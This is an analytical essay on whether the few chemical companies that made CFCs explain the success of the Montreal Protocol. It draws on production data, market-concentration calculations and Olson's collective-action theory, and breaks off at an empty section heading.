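# Did the small number of CFC producers make the ozone treaty succeed?

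## How many companies made CFCs, and what is their small number said to explain?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemical companies began making them in the 1930s as refrigerants, and later also sold them as propellants for spray cans, gases for expanding plastic foam, and solvents for cleaning metal parts and circuit boards. CFCs are stable, nonflammable and low in toxicity, and they were cheap to produce. They also destroy stratospheric ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFC production, and within a few years they agreed to phase it out. Most people who study environmental treaties consider this one a success, and many of them cite the small number of CFC producers as one of the reasons.

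The small number of CFC producers could have been necessary for the ozone treaty's success (the treaty would have failed without it), sufficient (any industry as concentrated would have reached an agreement), or only facilitating (it made success cheaper, faster or more likely, but the treaty could have succeeded without it). Choosing among these requires knowing roughly how few producers there were and how people who cite their small number think it helped the treaty.

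### The chemicals and the treaty

CFCs are harmful because they are so stable, the same property that made them useful. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of how the chemical company DuPont handled the regulation of CFCs, begins with the British scientist James Lovelock, who measured CFCs in the air in the early 1970s and found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down and rain doesn't wash them out. In the stratosphere, sunlight splits CFCs and releases their chlorine. A chlorine atom then removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom,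 which releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine atom can then repeat the cycle, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

A tonne of CFC does much the same damage wherever it is released, and the damage continues for decades. A country that stops producing CFCs on its own gains little if production moves elsewhere. Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (2014), in *Governing the invisible commons*, conclude that regulation needed near-global participation and a way to stop participants from shifting their emissions to countries that stayed out.

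In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to joint research and to unspecified "appropriate" measures. The same year, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and entered into force on 1 January 1989. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy, sets out the original terms. Industrial countries had to hold production and consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut them to 80% of that level by July 1993 and 50% by July 1998. For halons, related chemicals that contain bromine and are used in fire extinguishers, the protocol required only a freeze from 1992.

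At London in 1990 the parties replaced the goal of a 50% cut with an end to CFC production by 2000, and at Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, describes the procedure that made this speed possible. A two-thirds majority can tighten the timetable for a substance already on the list, and six months after notification the change binds every party, including those that did not vote for it. Developing countries had easier terms from the start. Those that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per head a year, known as Article 5 countries, could meet each limit up to ten years late, and from 1990 a fund financed by industrial countries helped them with the cost.

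The treaty defines production as the quantity a country makes minus whatever it destroys by approved methods. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so it doesn't show who used the chemical. Countries add up their CFCs after weighting each by its ozone-depletion potential, a scale on which CFC-11 counts as 1 and CFC-113 as 0.8. The limits apply to countries, and each government had to pass them on to companies in its own way. The United States gave every producer a production allowance, a permit to make a stated quantity in a given year, based on what the company had made in 1986. Those allowances are the best surviving evidence of what each company made.

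### What people claim for the small number

Adil Najam, of Boston University, gives the usual version in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy. A small number of companies produced CFCs, he points out. DuPont, the market leader, accounted for a quarter of world production, so that when DuPont accepted a phase-out the whole industry could follow. In the same article Matthew Paterson, of the University of Manchester, credits the low number of stakeholders and adds that "it's easier to get 20 people to agree than 200." (Paterson's remark is really about delegations. He is explaining why it helped that the United Nations Environment Programme kept the talks out of the General Assembly. It is easy to slide from few countries to few companies here, and the two need separate counts.)

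The small number of producers is also said to explain why the treaty could be enforced after it was signed. According to *LAWS666 — Unit 10 — Background and Issues*, a set of notes for a law course, a limited number of factories could make CFCs in the late 1980s, so it was possible to monitor production quantities to enforce the treaty.

The small number of CFC producers is said to have made the treaty easier to negotiate, monitor and enforce. The claim about negotiation is that governments had few companies to consult and win over, and that one company's change of mind could persuade the rest. The claim about monitoring is that someone could work out how much CFC the world was making by watching a few sites and a few sets of accounts. The claim about enforcement is that a government knew whom to punish for exceeding a limit, and that a newcomer could hardly set up a plant unnoticed.

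Any one of the three claims can be true without the others. A few firms with a great deal to lose are easy to monitor but may be very hard to persuade. Epstein and colleagues list the limited number of major producers among the features that earlier studies credit for the treaty's success, yet they judge that the producers as a group were well placed to organise against a treaty. The claims also depend on different counts. Persuasion depends on the number of companies and of governments that speak for them, monitoring on the number of factories, and enforcement on the number of countries that have factories and what those countries are willing to do about them.

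Some scholars give less weight to the number of producers. DeSombre attributes the treaty's success mainly to obligations that the parties could adjust as the science changed, rules that gave industry a reason to develop substitutes, and money and time for developing countries. Maxwell and Briscoe hold that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. In their account, the small number of producers affected the incentives, because a few large chemical companies could expect to share the market for substitutes among themselves.

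### Between five and twenty companies

Published counts of CFC producers run from about five to about twenty. Most of the spread comes from what each author chose to count.

The longest list of CFC makers comes from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body, which had accountants collect figures from producers around the world. Its *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists twenty reporting companies. FC-11 and FC-12 are older names for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types. One of the twenty, Union Carbide, had stopped production in 1977. Of the nineteen still active, five were American, eight western European, four Japanese, one Canadian and one Australian. The Canadian company was DuPont Canada, so there were at most eighteen independent groups. The association also knew of two small makers in India that were not on the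 list (two more in Argentina had stopped production in 1979) and of production in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe, for which it had tonnage estimates but no list of plants.

Some companies on the same list operated in several countries. DuPont reported for subsidiaries in the Netherlands, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, and the French firm Ugine Kuhlmann for others in Australia, Spain and Venezuela. An inspector would therefore have had more sites to visit than the number of companies suggests.

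Maxwell and Briscoe give a lower figure than these nineteen, describing an industry "with fewer than half a dozen major producers", but they don't say how large a "major" producer is. The two figures are compatible if the industry had a few large firms and a greater number of small ones. Epstein and colleagues describe a similar pattern, with a fairly large number of producers worldwide and a much smaller number, concentrated in the United States and Europe, that accounted for a considerable part of the emissions.

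Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, counts thirteen CFC producers among the founding members of two joint programmes that the industry set up in late 1987 and early 1988 to test substitute chemicals for toxicity and environmental effects. Membership had grown to seventeen by the mid-1990s, while CFC production was falling, so it is better read as a count of the firms that wanted a place in the market for substitutes than as a census of CFC makers. In a narrower arrangement of the same kind, eight companies (DuPont, Akzo, Allied-Signal, Atochem, Daikin, ISC Chemicals, Pennwalt and Solvay) agreed to share toxicity results on one substitute, HCFC-141b, according to The Scientist's *Industry Briefs*.

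McDonald lists seven American companies that made CFCs or halons: DuPont, Allied-Signal, Pennwalt, Kaiser, Racon, ICI Americas and Great Lakes Chemical. The American production allowances list ICI Americas and Great Lakes for halons but for none of the five CFCs in the original treaty. That leaves five American CFC makers in the late 1980s, the same five businesses that the trade association had listed for 1981, when Racon belonged to Essex Chemical.

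The five producers were about to become four. McDonald reports that in 1989 the French company Atochem had just bought Racon, the smallest, and that Atochem's parent, Elf Aquitaine, had made an offer for Pennwalt, the third largest. The French state owned 58% of Elf Aquitaine. By the time the limits took effect, then, one of the producers belonged to a company controlled by a foreign government, and any account in which American officials dealt with a few American companies has to allow for that.

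The claim that few companies made CFCs is true, within limits. In the early 1980s, around twenty companies made them outside the communist countries, perhaps five or six of them on a large scale. The United States had five producers in total.

### DuPont's share, and when it held it

Najam gives no date for the figure that DuPont made a quarter of the world's CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe write that by the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Those figures are from a decade before the negotiations, and they measure capacity, which is usually higher than actual production.

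American consumers turned away from CFC spray cans after 1974, and the US government banned most of them in 1978, while European governments let the use continue. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and the other American producers lost 20% of the global market. DuPont's own world share probably fell as a result.

American production allowances allow a rough check, for 1986, of the claim that DuPont made a quarter of the world's CFCs. eCFR's *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*, the online text of the American regulation, lists them by company to the kilogram. DuPont's American plants made 98,679 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 that year, about 13% of the 749,000 tonnes made worldwide by companies that reported to the trade association. DuPont's foreign subsidiaries made more, but the American allowances don't cover their output. To bring DuPont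 to a quarter of the reported total, they would have needed to make nearly 90,000 tonnes, almost as much as the American plants, which is possible but seems unlikely. DuPont's share may have been closer to a quarter if CFC-113, a solvent in which it was stronger, is included. Even so, the figure is safest when applied to the mid-1970s, and writers who apply it to 1987 are probably overstating DuPont's share.

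### Where the output came from

The trade association collected figures from companies and published totals, so the world market is shown by region. McDonald reproduces the figures for CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the two years around the signing. The percentages of the total are calculated from these figures.

| Region | 1986 (thousand tonnes) | Share of total | 1987 (thousand tonnes) | Share of total | Growth |
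|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Community | 372 | 49.7% | 376 | 46.6% | 1.1% |
| United States | 238 | 31.8% | 242 | 30.0% | 1.7% |
| Other | 139 | 18.6% | 189 | 23.4% | 36.0% |
| Total | 749 | | 807 | | 7.7% |

Two jurisdictions made four-fifths of the reported output in 1986. The European Community had twelve member states, but the treaty let it act as one under the limits. Japan said at a 1989 meeting in Helsinki that it had made about 73,000 tonnes of the two chemicals in 1986, which would be just over half of "other". If Japan's figure is comparable with the industry's, three jurisdictions made about 91% of everything in the table. That share is stronger evidence than any count of companies that the negotiation was easy because few parties mattered.

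The 1987 figures fit the explanation less well. Output outside the European Community and the United States grew by 50,000 tonnes in a single year, which was 86% of all the growth in the table. The table covers only companies that reported to the association, and these were mostly American, European and Japanese firms with subsidiaries in Latin America, Australia and elsewhere. So production could move to new countries while the number of companies stayed the same. A count of companies in 1987 would not have shown this kind of change, which matters to a treaty whose limits bind countries.

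The table also omits three of the five chemicals, including CFC-113, which was a large business by then. Japanese companies shipped 63,578 tonnes of it in 1986, mainly for cleaning electronic parts. That was nearly as much as their CFC-11 and CFC-12 combined. American companies made about 80,000 tonnes of CFC-113.

The bigger gap is the Soviet Union and China, which did not report their production. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated it for 1981. Soviet figures were available for 1968 to 1975 and showed production growing 18% a year. The association assumed that this growth had continued, added 15% for the rest of eastern Europe, and counted China's production as zero. On those assumptions, the Soviet bloc made about 120,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1981, compared with 638,000 for the reporting companies. Adding about 1,300 tonnes from India brings the non-reporting producers'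 share to about 16% of the world total.

This estimate assumes steady growth, which cannot hold for long. Five more years at 18% would put Soviet output in 1986 at roughly 238,000 tonnes, level with that of the United States, which is hard to believe. The assumption about China, if anything, makes the estimate too low. In 1989, McDonald still named the Soviet Union and China as the countries whose data would raise the world total if anyone had them. It seems that between a tenth and a fifth of world output was left out of the count in the 1980s, and that nobody in the West could be more exact. China, India and Russia would all become important producers later.

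### How concentrated was the market?

A simple count of companies gives DuPont and Racon equal weight, regardless of size. Economists prefer a measure that accounts for size, most commonly the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while four equal firms score 2,500 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture.

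The American allowances in eCFR contain what is needed to work it out for 1986. (The chemical names in the printed table sit one row away from where they belong, a slip that affects no company's total.)

| Company | CFC-11 and CFC-12 (tonnes) | Share | All five CFCs (tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 98,679 | 41.4% | 165,602 | 50.4% |
| Allied-Signal | 58,782 | 24.6% | 82,060 | 25.0% |
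| Elf Atochem | 52,911 | 22.2% | 52,911 | 16.1% |
| LaRoche | 28,187 | 11.8% | 28,187 | 8.6% |
| Total | 238,560 | | 328,760 | |
| Index | about 2,950 | | about 3,490 | |

The total for CFC-11 and CFC-12 agrees with the trade association's figure of 238,000 tonnes for the United States. This is reassuring because the two figures were published through different routes.

DuPont's half share accounted for most of the market's measured concentration. A firm with 50% of a market adds 2,500 to the concentration index, however many rivals divide the rest. Across all five CFCs, the American market was about as concentrated as one with three equal firms. The market for the solvent CFC-113 was more concentrated, with DuPont at 73% and Allied-Signal at 27%, and DuPont supplied all the CFC-115.

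The 1995 regulation attributes 1986 output to later owners. Judging by the purchases of 1989, Elf Atochem's entry combines the output of Pennwalt and Racon, which were still separate firms in 1986. LaRoche seems to be listed in place of Kaiser. If Pennwalt was the third largest producer and Racon the smallest, as McDonald says, splitting Elf Atochem's entry lowers the index for all five CFCs only slightly, to between 3,360 and 3,490.

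Nobody has published the world market shares this calculation needs, but assumed shares can show the order of magnitude. If DuPont really had 25% and twelve equal rivals had 6.25% each, the index would be 625 plus twelve times 39, or about 1,100. The rivals were not actually equal, and if four of them had 12% each and the other eight split the rest equally, the index would be about 1,290. On these assumptions, the world market was about as concentrated as one with eight or nine equal firms, compared with three for the American market.

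Which of the two figures matters depends on whether buyers in one region could buy from producers in another. Maxwell and Briscoe note that CFCs cost a lot to transport relative to their price, so companies built their plants near large markets. Where that holds, the number of producers worldwide matters little to a refrigerator factory in Ohio, which must either buy from American producers or pay for the freight.

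American data support this. In the 2012 printed edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the company table in *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances* is followed by a list of consumption allowances, which cover imports as well as production. Six firms on the CFC-11 list made none of it in the United States, among them ICI Americas, Hoechst Celanese and the Japanese trading house Sumitomo. Together they held about 3% of the allowances, so at least for CFC-11, the American market in 1986 was almost closed to firms that didn't produce there.

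Producers in the European Community, by contrast, exported 111,449 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, or 30% of their output, according to McDonald. Freight costs did not prevent that trade, although much of it presumably went to countries with no plants of their own, where every supplier had to pay freight. The European market was probably also less concentrated than the American one. If western Europe still had the eight producers it had in 1981, its concentration index was at least 1,250, the minimum for eight companies, but could have been higher.

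Officials in Washington were dealing with a market that DuPont led by a wide margin, but in the international talks DuPont was one of several large firms. The others were based in their own regions, backed by their own governments, and had customers DuPont could not easily take from them. DuPont's 1986 decision to support international limits must therefore have influenced those companies by some means other than its market share.

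### The users

The claim draws its force from the contrast between the few companies that made CFCs and the many that bought them. People speak of thousands of buyers, which is surely right, but a count is hard to find because the figures from the time measure jobs, money and appliances. In 1975 a DuPont spokesman estimated that industries directly tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. He was arguing against regulation and had every reason to define those industries broadly. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* gives a more solid figure, reporting that all of the 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers made in American factories in 1987 used CFCs. A repair trade topped up the refrigerant in these appliances and in most cars with air conditioning.

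Falkner describes CFC users as too diverse to coordinate their activities, ranging from small refrigeration workshops to large electronics manufacturers. The mix of users also differed by country. Spray cans accounted for 53% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the European Community consumed in 1986. In Japan, cleaning electronic parts accounted for 47% of all CFC shipments, and in Canada refrigeration was the largest use, at 36%. A rule aimed at users would have had to be different in each place.

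Some CFC users, though, were large or well organized. In 1975 the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other large companies did the same. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that this put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk before any federal ban. In the late 1980s the European Community agreed with the federation of European aerosol producers to cut the industry's CFC use by 90% by the end of 1990. So some groups of users also had a few large firms, or a trade association that could represent many small ones, and these groups moved early. Spray cans also had cheap alternatives to CFCs, which helped, so small numbers alone don't explain the speed of the change.

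The negotiators set limits on production and trade rather than on use, because few companies made the chemicals and, according to McDonald, the people who used and disposed of them were "widely dispersed" and "extremely difficult to monitor and control". They did this even though less than 2% of CFCs and halons escaped during production, and nearly all the rest reached the air during use, testing and disposal.

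## What does collective-action theory say about small groups of producers?

The usual argument that a few producers are easier to deal with than many comes from the American economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that small groups can often get what their members jointly want, but large groups mostly can't, even when every member would benefit. Olson wrote about lobbies, trade unions and farm organisations rather than treaties. His argument does apply to CFC producers, but it doesn't obviously favour the treaty, because an industry that can organise easily can oppose a limit as well as support one.

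### When one member will pay for everyone

Olson started from the idea of a collective good, a benefit that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. A tariff is a collective good for the firms in the protected industry, because even a firm that gave nothing to the campaign for it sells at the higher price. All the firms want the tariff, but each would prefer that the others pay for the campaign.

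Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, C the cost of obtaining it, and F the fraction of V that goes to one particular member. That member gains F × V, so it will pay the entire cost itself if

F × V > C, or equivalently F > C/V.

If at least one member passes this test, Olson expected the group to get the good.

Suppose a tariff is worth $100 million to an industry and the campaign for it costs $10 million. The ratio of cost to benefit, C/V, is then 0.1, and any firm that receives more than a tenth of the benefit would pay for the whole campaign itself. With five equal firms, each gains $20 million, so any one of them could pay the full $10 million and still come out $10 million ahead.

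Suppose a $10 million campaign would win a tariff worth $100 million to an industry of 5,000 equal firms. Each firm would gain $20,000, so none would fund the campaign alone. If they split the bill, each would pay $2,000 for that $20,000 gain. But a firm that keeps its $2,000 cuts the campaign's budget by only 0.02%, and it still benefits from the tariff if the others pay. Every firm can reason this way, so probably none will pay.

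Olson called a group like the five firms privileged, because at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. The 5,000 firms are a latent group, one so large that nobody notices whether any single member contributes. A latent group does nothing unless someone compels its members or gives only contributors a separate reward. An intermediate group falls between the two. No member would pay alone, but the members are few enough to notice when one stops paying. If the campaign cost $30 million, the five firms would be an intermediate group, since one firm gains only $20 million but two gain $40 million between them. Olson thought the outcome for such a group was indeterminate. A firm might keep paying for fear that the others would stop if it did, or it might stop and gamble that they would continue.

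Even a privileged group gets less of the good than would be best for its members overall. A firm that gets a fifth of the benefit stops spending once another dollar brings the industry less than $5, because its own share is then less than a dollar. The industry would gain from spending until another dollar brought in only $1. The largest member also tends to pay most of the cost, because once it has bought as much as it wants, the smaller members get that amount for free and have little reason to buy more.

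In this formula the fraction F matters more than the number of members. If one firm gets half of the benefit and 4,999 small firms share the rest, the large firm will pay even for the $30 million campaign, because it gains $50 million. DuPont made half of American CFCs, so it was in roughly this position within the United States for anything that benefited producers in proportion to their output. Its share of the world market was much smaller, so at that level it would have paid alone only for much cheaper collective goods.

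### The smallest coalition of states that gains

The companies that made CFCs and the states they operated in are separate groups with different interests. An intact ozone layer is a collective good for states. Epstein and colleagues describe it as very nearly a pure public good, since one country's protection from ultraviolet light takes nothing away from another's. A chemical company, as a company, gets almost none of that benefit. If V is what the ozone layer is worth to the world, then F for any producer is close to zero, whether there are five producers or 500. Olson's formula therefore gives no reason to expect chemical companies to protect the ozone layer just because they are few.

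States are better candidates, and political scientists had already applied the idea of a privileged group to them. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* describes a theory from the early 1970s that treated free trade as a public good dependent on one dominant state, a distribution of power like that in a privileged group. Critics later disputed both that free trade is a public good and that supplying it requires a privileged group. The one-state version fits ozone poorly because the United States made under a third of the reported CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, so by stopping alone it could have prevented at most that share of the new production.

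A few states together might achieve what one cannot. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, a 1973 paper on choices that affect other people, the economist Thomas Schelling asked how many members of a group must cooperate for the cooperators to be better off, even if nobody else does. This number is usually written k. Russell Hardin made it central to his account of how large groups sometimes act together, and Duncan Snidal used it to argue that several middling states can replace a single dominant one.

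Suppose 20 states make equal amounts of a harmful chemical. Each state that stops pays $10 million a year and spares every state, including itself, $3 million of damage. A state that stops alone loses $7 million. If three states stop together, each avoids $9 million of damage but still loses $1 million. If four stop, each avoids $12 million and gains $2 million overall, so k is four. The other 16 states also avoid $12 million each and pay nothing.

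With the same numbers, a coalition can stall at its minimum size of four. If one of the four leaders leaves, the other three lose money by continuing, so they will presumably resume production, and the state that left will lose its $2 million gain. Each of the four therefore has a reason to stay. In a coalition of five, each member gains $5 million, but a member that leaves gains $12 million, because the other four still benefit from continuing and can be expected to do so. So a treaty can attract its first few members and still need a further penalty or reward to bring in everyone else.

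The total number of states hardly matters in this calculation, because adding 150 states that make none of the chemical would leave k at four. Unequal output can make k smaller, because a large producer contributes more by stopping. The European Community and the United States accounted for four-fifths of reported output, so together they could make most of any reduction. Whether they would gain by doing so depends on how much each valued the ozone layer and what the cuts would cost, which production figures don't measure.

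The example also assumes that states outside the coalition don't produce more when states inside it stop. If outsiders replace half of every cut, each cut prevents $1.5 million of damage instead of $3 million, and k rises from four to seven. If they replace the whole cut, no coalition gains, however large. Such replacement is a serious problem for a treaty on a chemical that any country with a competent chemical industry can learn to make. Having few producing states at signing helps only if something keeps the number from growing.

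### What a small industry organises to get

Companies organise to raise their own profits, most obviously by defeating a costly regulation. Olson thought American business was so well represented in politics because it is divided into industries that mostly contain few firms. He cited a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than twenty members. The CFC makers were a group of about that size, and they acted together. Maxwell and Briscoe report that in the 1970s DuPont and other companies spent $3–5 million on joint research to support or refute the theory that CFCs destroy ozone.

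Olson would have expected such an industry to beat a much larger public that has more at stake in total but much less per person. But he limited this advantage to narrow questions, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, which an industry tends to win because nobody else has organised to oppose it. On questions that divide a whole country, an industry faces other organised groups, and Olson saw no special advantage for business there. A rule about refrigerants is a narrow question if nobody outside the trade has heard of it, but CFCs drew much wider attention after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, at least in the United States.

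Producers can also want a limit on their own output, because scarcity raises the price. Suppose five equal firms make a chemical at a cost of $1,000 a tonne. Buyers will take 100,000 tonnes a year at $1,200 a tonne, and the price rises by $10 for every 1,000 tonnes cut from the annual supply. Without a limit, each firm makes the most profit by producing 20,000 tonnes a year if the others do the same.

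| Situation | Output per firm (tonnes) | Price per tonne | Yearly profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20,000 | $1,200 | $4.0 million |
| All cut by 20% | 16,000 | $1,400 | $6.4 million |
| One firm ignores the 20% cut | 28,000 (others 16,000) | $1,280 | $7.8 million (others $4.5 million) |
| All cut by 50% | 10,000 | $1,700 | $7.0 million |
| All cut by 80% | 4,000 | $2,000 | $4.0 million |
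| All stop | 0 | none | 0 |

A 20% cut raises every firm's profit by 60%. But each firm can earn still more by breaking the agreement if it expects the others to keep to it. As the firms raise their output, the price falls until each is back at 20,000 tonnes and $4.0 million in profit. Five firms that watch each other closely might keep to the cut for a while, although competition law in many countries would forbid the agreement. At a price of $1,400, a newcomer that can also make the chemical for $1,000 would profit by entering the market. Olson observed that firms trying to raise a price usually need every firm in the market to take part, because a single outsider can take the benefit. This gives each firm an incentive to hold out for a better deal, so even a small group can fail to agree.

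A government can remove the difficulty by issuing each firm a permit for 16,000 tonnes, punishing any firm that exceeds it, and refusing permits to newcomers. The American production allowances took much the same form. Firms that compete for customers can still cooperate in asking for such a law. Olson observed that firms generally want as few rivals as possible in their market but welcome all the allies they can find when they ask a government for something.

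Having few firms makes the industry more likely to ask for the cap, but the cap would be profitable even with many firms. If 5,000 tiny firms supplied the same market, competition would push the price down to about $1,000 and leave them almost no profit. A legal cap of 80,000 tonnes would then bring them about $32 million in total, compared with an extra $12 million for the five large firms. But each tiny firm would get only $6,400, and Olson would not expect it to pay for a lobbyist.

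The last two rows of the table matter for the ozone treaty. In this example the firms gain from any cut smaller than 80%, and they lose everything if production ends, unless they have something else to sell. Higher prices could by themselves explain why a producer would accept the 50% cut in the original protocol. They can't explain why it would accept a phase-out. (The exact figures depend on the assumed demand. If buyers can easily switch to another product, the price rises less and the gain shrinks or disappears.)

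CFC makers had some reason to like a cap. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the loss of the American spray-can market left producers with spare capacity, and that CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. They concede that outsiders might have seen the limits DuPont accepted in 1986 as a way to prop up prices, but they believe DuPont saw a freeze as the first step towards selling substitutes. DuPont could have had both motives, and both would have led it to support the same policy until the talks turned from a cap to a phase-out.

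### Who gains and who pays

In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, Oye and Maxwell (1994) argue from a set of environmental cases that whether a rule lasts depends largely on whether a concentrated industry bears its costs or receives its benefits. In an "Olsonian" situation, a few firms bear the costs and the benefits are spread over many people. The firms fight the rule more effectively than the public defends it, so the rule is unstable. In a "Stiglerian" situation, the regulated firms benefit and the costs are spread thinly. The term refers to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often seek regulation for their own profit. Here the firms lobby for the rule, few people bother to oppose it, and it tends to survive.

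The output cap in the table is Stiglerian because the 20% cut earns each firm an extra $2.4 million a year, while buyers pay an extra $200 a tonne. Buyers may barely notice the increase if the chemical is a small part of the price of a refrigerator, as Maxwell and Briscoe say CFCs were. A phase-out would be Olsonian for the same five firms if they had no substitute to sell. In Olsonian situations, Oye and Maxwell propose compensating the firms that lose from regulation, to bring their incentives closer to those of firms that gain from it.

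Using this distinction to explain a treaty that has already succeeded means identifying who expected to profit while the rule was still in doubt. Later profits are easy to mistake for the cause, because somebody usually profits from a rule that has lasted for years.

The theory implies that having few producers helps a treaty only if those producers support it. A firm will support a treaty if it expects more profit with the treaty than without it, and its profit without the treaty may be quite different from its profit today. For example, a firm might earn $4 million now but expect its own government to restrict it even without a treaty, which would reduce its profit to $2 million while foreign rivals expanded. The firm would then gain from a treaty that restricted everyone and left it with $3 million, even though it would prefer no rules at all.

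The firms that expect to gain from the treaty must also have enough influence. If the two largest producers expect opposite results, the treaty has a well-funded opponent as well as a well-funded supporter, even though the industry is concentrated. The firms that expect to lose must be too weak to stop the treaty, or someone must compensate them. The supporters must also have an interest in the treaty's actual goal, since a firm that wants a 50% cut because it would raise prices becomes an opponent when governments propose to end production.

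If these conditions fail, a treaty would be more likely to succeed with many small producers, who would find it harder to organise against it. On this reasoning, concentration can't be sufficient for success, because it makes producers more effective at getting what they want but doesn't determine what they want.

### Is Olson right about size?

Olson's claim about group size has met serious objections, and some of them change how it applies to CFCs.

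In the tariff example the total benefit was fixed at $100 million, so each firm's share shrank as the number of firms grew. With many collective goods, each member's benefit doesn't depend on the size of the group. If every firm gained $20 million however many others there were, each of 5,000 firms would still be willing to pay $10 million alone. Olson knew this was possible but thought it unimportant in practice, because he assumed that anything a large group wants costs far more than it is worth to a single member. This assumption about costs is often reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the size of the group. A country's benefit from the ozone layer doesn't shrink when another country joins the group. But firms do have to share the benefit of the higher price that an output cap brings, because each tonne one firm sells leaves less for the others to sell. Olson's claim about size therefore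 fits the companies better than the states.

Esteban and Ray make a more mathematical objection in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, which models groups that lobby against one another for a prize. They show that if the cost of lobbying rises steeply enough with each member's effort (at least as steeply as the square of the effort), larger groups are more effective, even when the members have to divide the prize among themselves. As a simplified example, suppose a member's effort a costs a³/3, so that the next unit of effort costs a². If each unit of effort is worth B to the group and the n members share this equally, each member works until a² = B/n. The total effort is then n × √(B/n), or √(nB), which grows with n. Going from five members to 5,000 cuts each member's effort by a factor of about 32 but raises the group's total by the same factor, because small efforts cost each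 member very little.

This is a good reason to doubt Olson's claim when people lobby with their own time, since a tenth evening of meetings is harder to give up than the first. It is probably a weaker reason for companies, which mostly lobby with money. The second million dollars buys about as much of lawyers' time as the first, so the cost rises less steeply. In the model, larger groups can still win then, but only if enough of the prize is a good that members can share without dividing it.

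Differences among members also complicate the claim. If members differ in size, one of them is more likely to pass Olson's test and pay for everyone, but if they want different things, agreement is harder. The economist Gary Libecap lists four things that make it costly to settle who may use a shared resource: such differences, scientific uncertainty, information that only some parties have, and the extent of compliance and new entry. He applies the list to the Montreal Protocol, national parks, trade in endangered species, ocean fisheries and greenhouse gases. A count of producers doesn't measure either kind of difference, and three companies with opposed interests might well take longer to agree than thirty with the same interest.

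Large groups do organise, and Olson argued that big lobbies survive by providing services that only members can get. His best example is the American Farm Bureau, whose members at first had privileged access to government advisers on farming methods. Its membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, after an agreement restricted the help advisers could give the organisation, even though its lobbying was bringing farmers more benefits than before. Farmers were also short of money for much of that time, which may explain part of the fall. Olson added that a group already organised for another purpose has much of the organisation it needs to act together. The European aerosol makers, for example, already had a trade association.

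Researchers who study shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems object that group size is only one of many factors in whether people cooperate. Epstein and colleagues apply this approach to the ozone treaty, using a database with about 200 variables and comparing 1977–1988 with 1989–2012. They suggest that the treaty may have succeeded because many features interacted, rather than because of any one or two. Several of these features also appear in well-run local commons. This explanation is plausible, but a single case can't show how much each feature contributed. Epstein and colleagues also coded the case largely from earlier studies, so their result isn't independent evidence that the number of producers mattered.

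This research shows that the rules a group adopts can change what it can do at a given size. Someone defending Olson could reply that most of it concerns fairly small communities whose members watch one another and punish cheating, which is where he would expect cooperation. Olson left some room for the effect of rules. He wrote that whether members notice a cheat depends on the group's information and institutions, and that a group can improve both by publishing who has contributed. He doubted that groups had ever achieved much this way beyond better information. Better information alone might matter for a treaty on chemicals, because governments that can see what every producer makes don't need there to be so few producers.

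## Did having few producers make the treaty easier to negotiate?

The small number of CFC producers can't by itself explain why governments agreed on binding international limits in 1987 and not before. The industry already had few producers in 1974, when Molina and Rowland published their warning.

The number of producers barely changed between 1972 and the mid-1990s. In 1972 DuPont invited the world's fluorocarbon makers to discuss what became of their products in the environment, and nineteen companies then set up a panel to pay for research (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). The trade association listed nineteen active producers in 1981, and about seventeen were still cooperating on substitutes in the mid-1990s. DuPont, the leading firm, probably had a smaller share of the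 market when the talks succeeded than when scientists first warned of the danger.

Governments had also tried to limit CFCs earlier. In April 1980, UNEP's governing council recommended that countries reduce their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and build no more capacity to make them, according to a UNEP background paper. The recommendation was not binding, and the Vienna Convention added no limits five years later.

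### The producers as opponents

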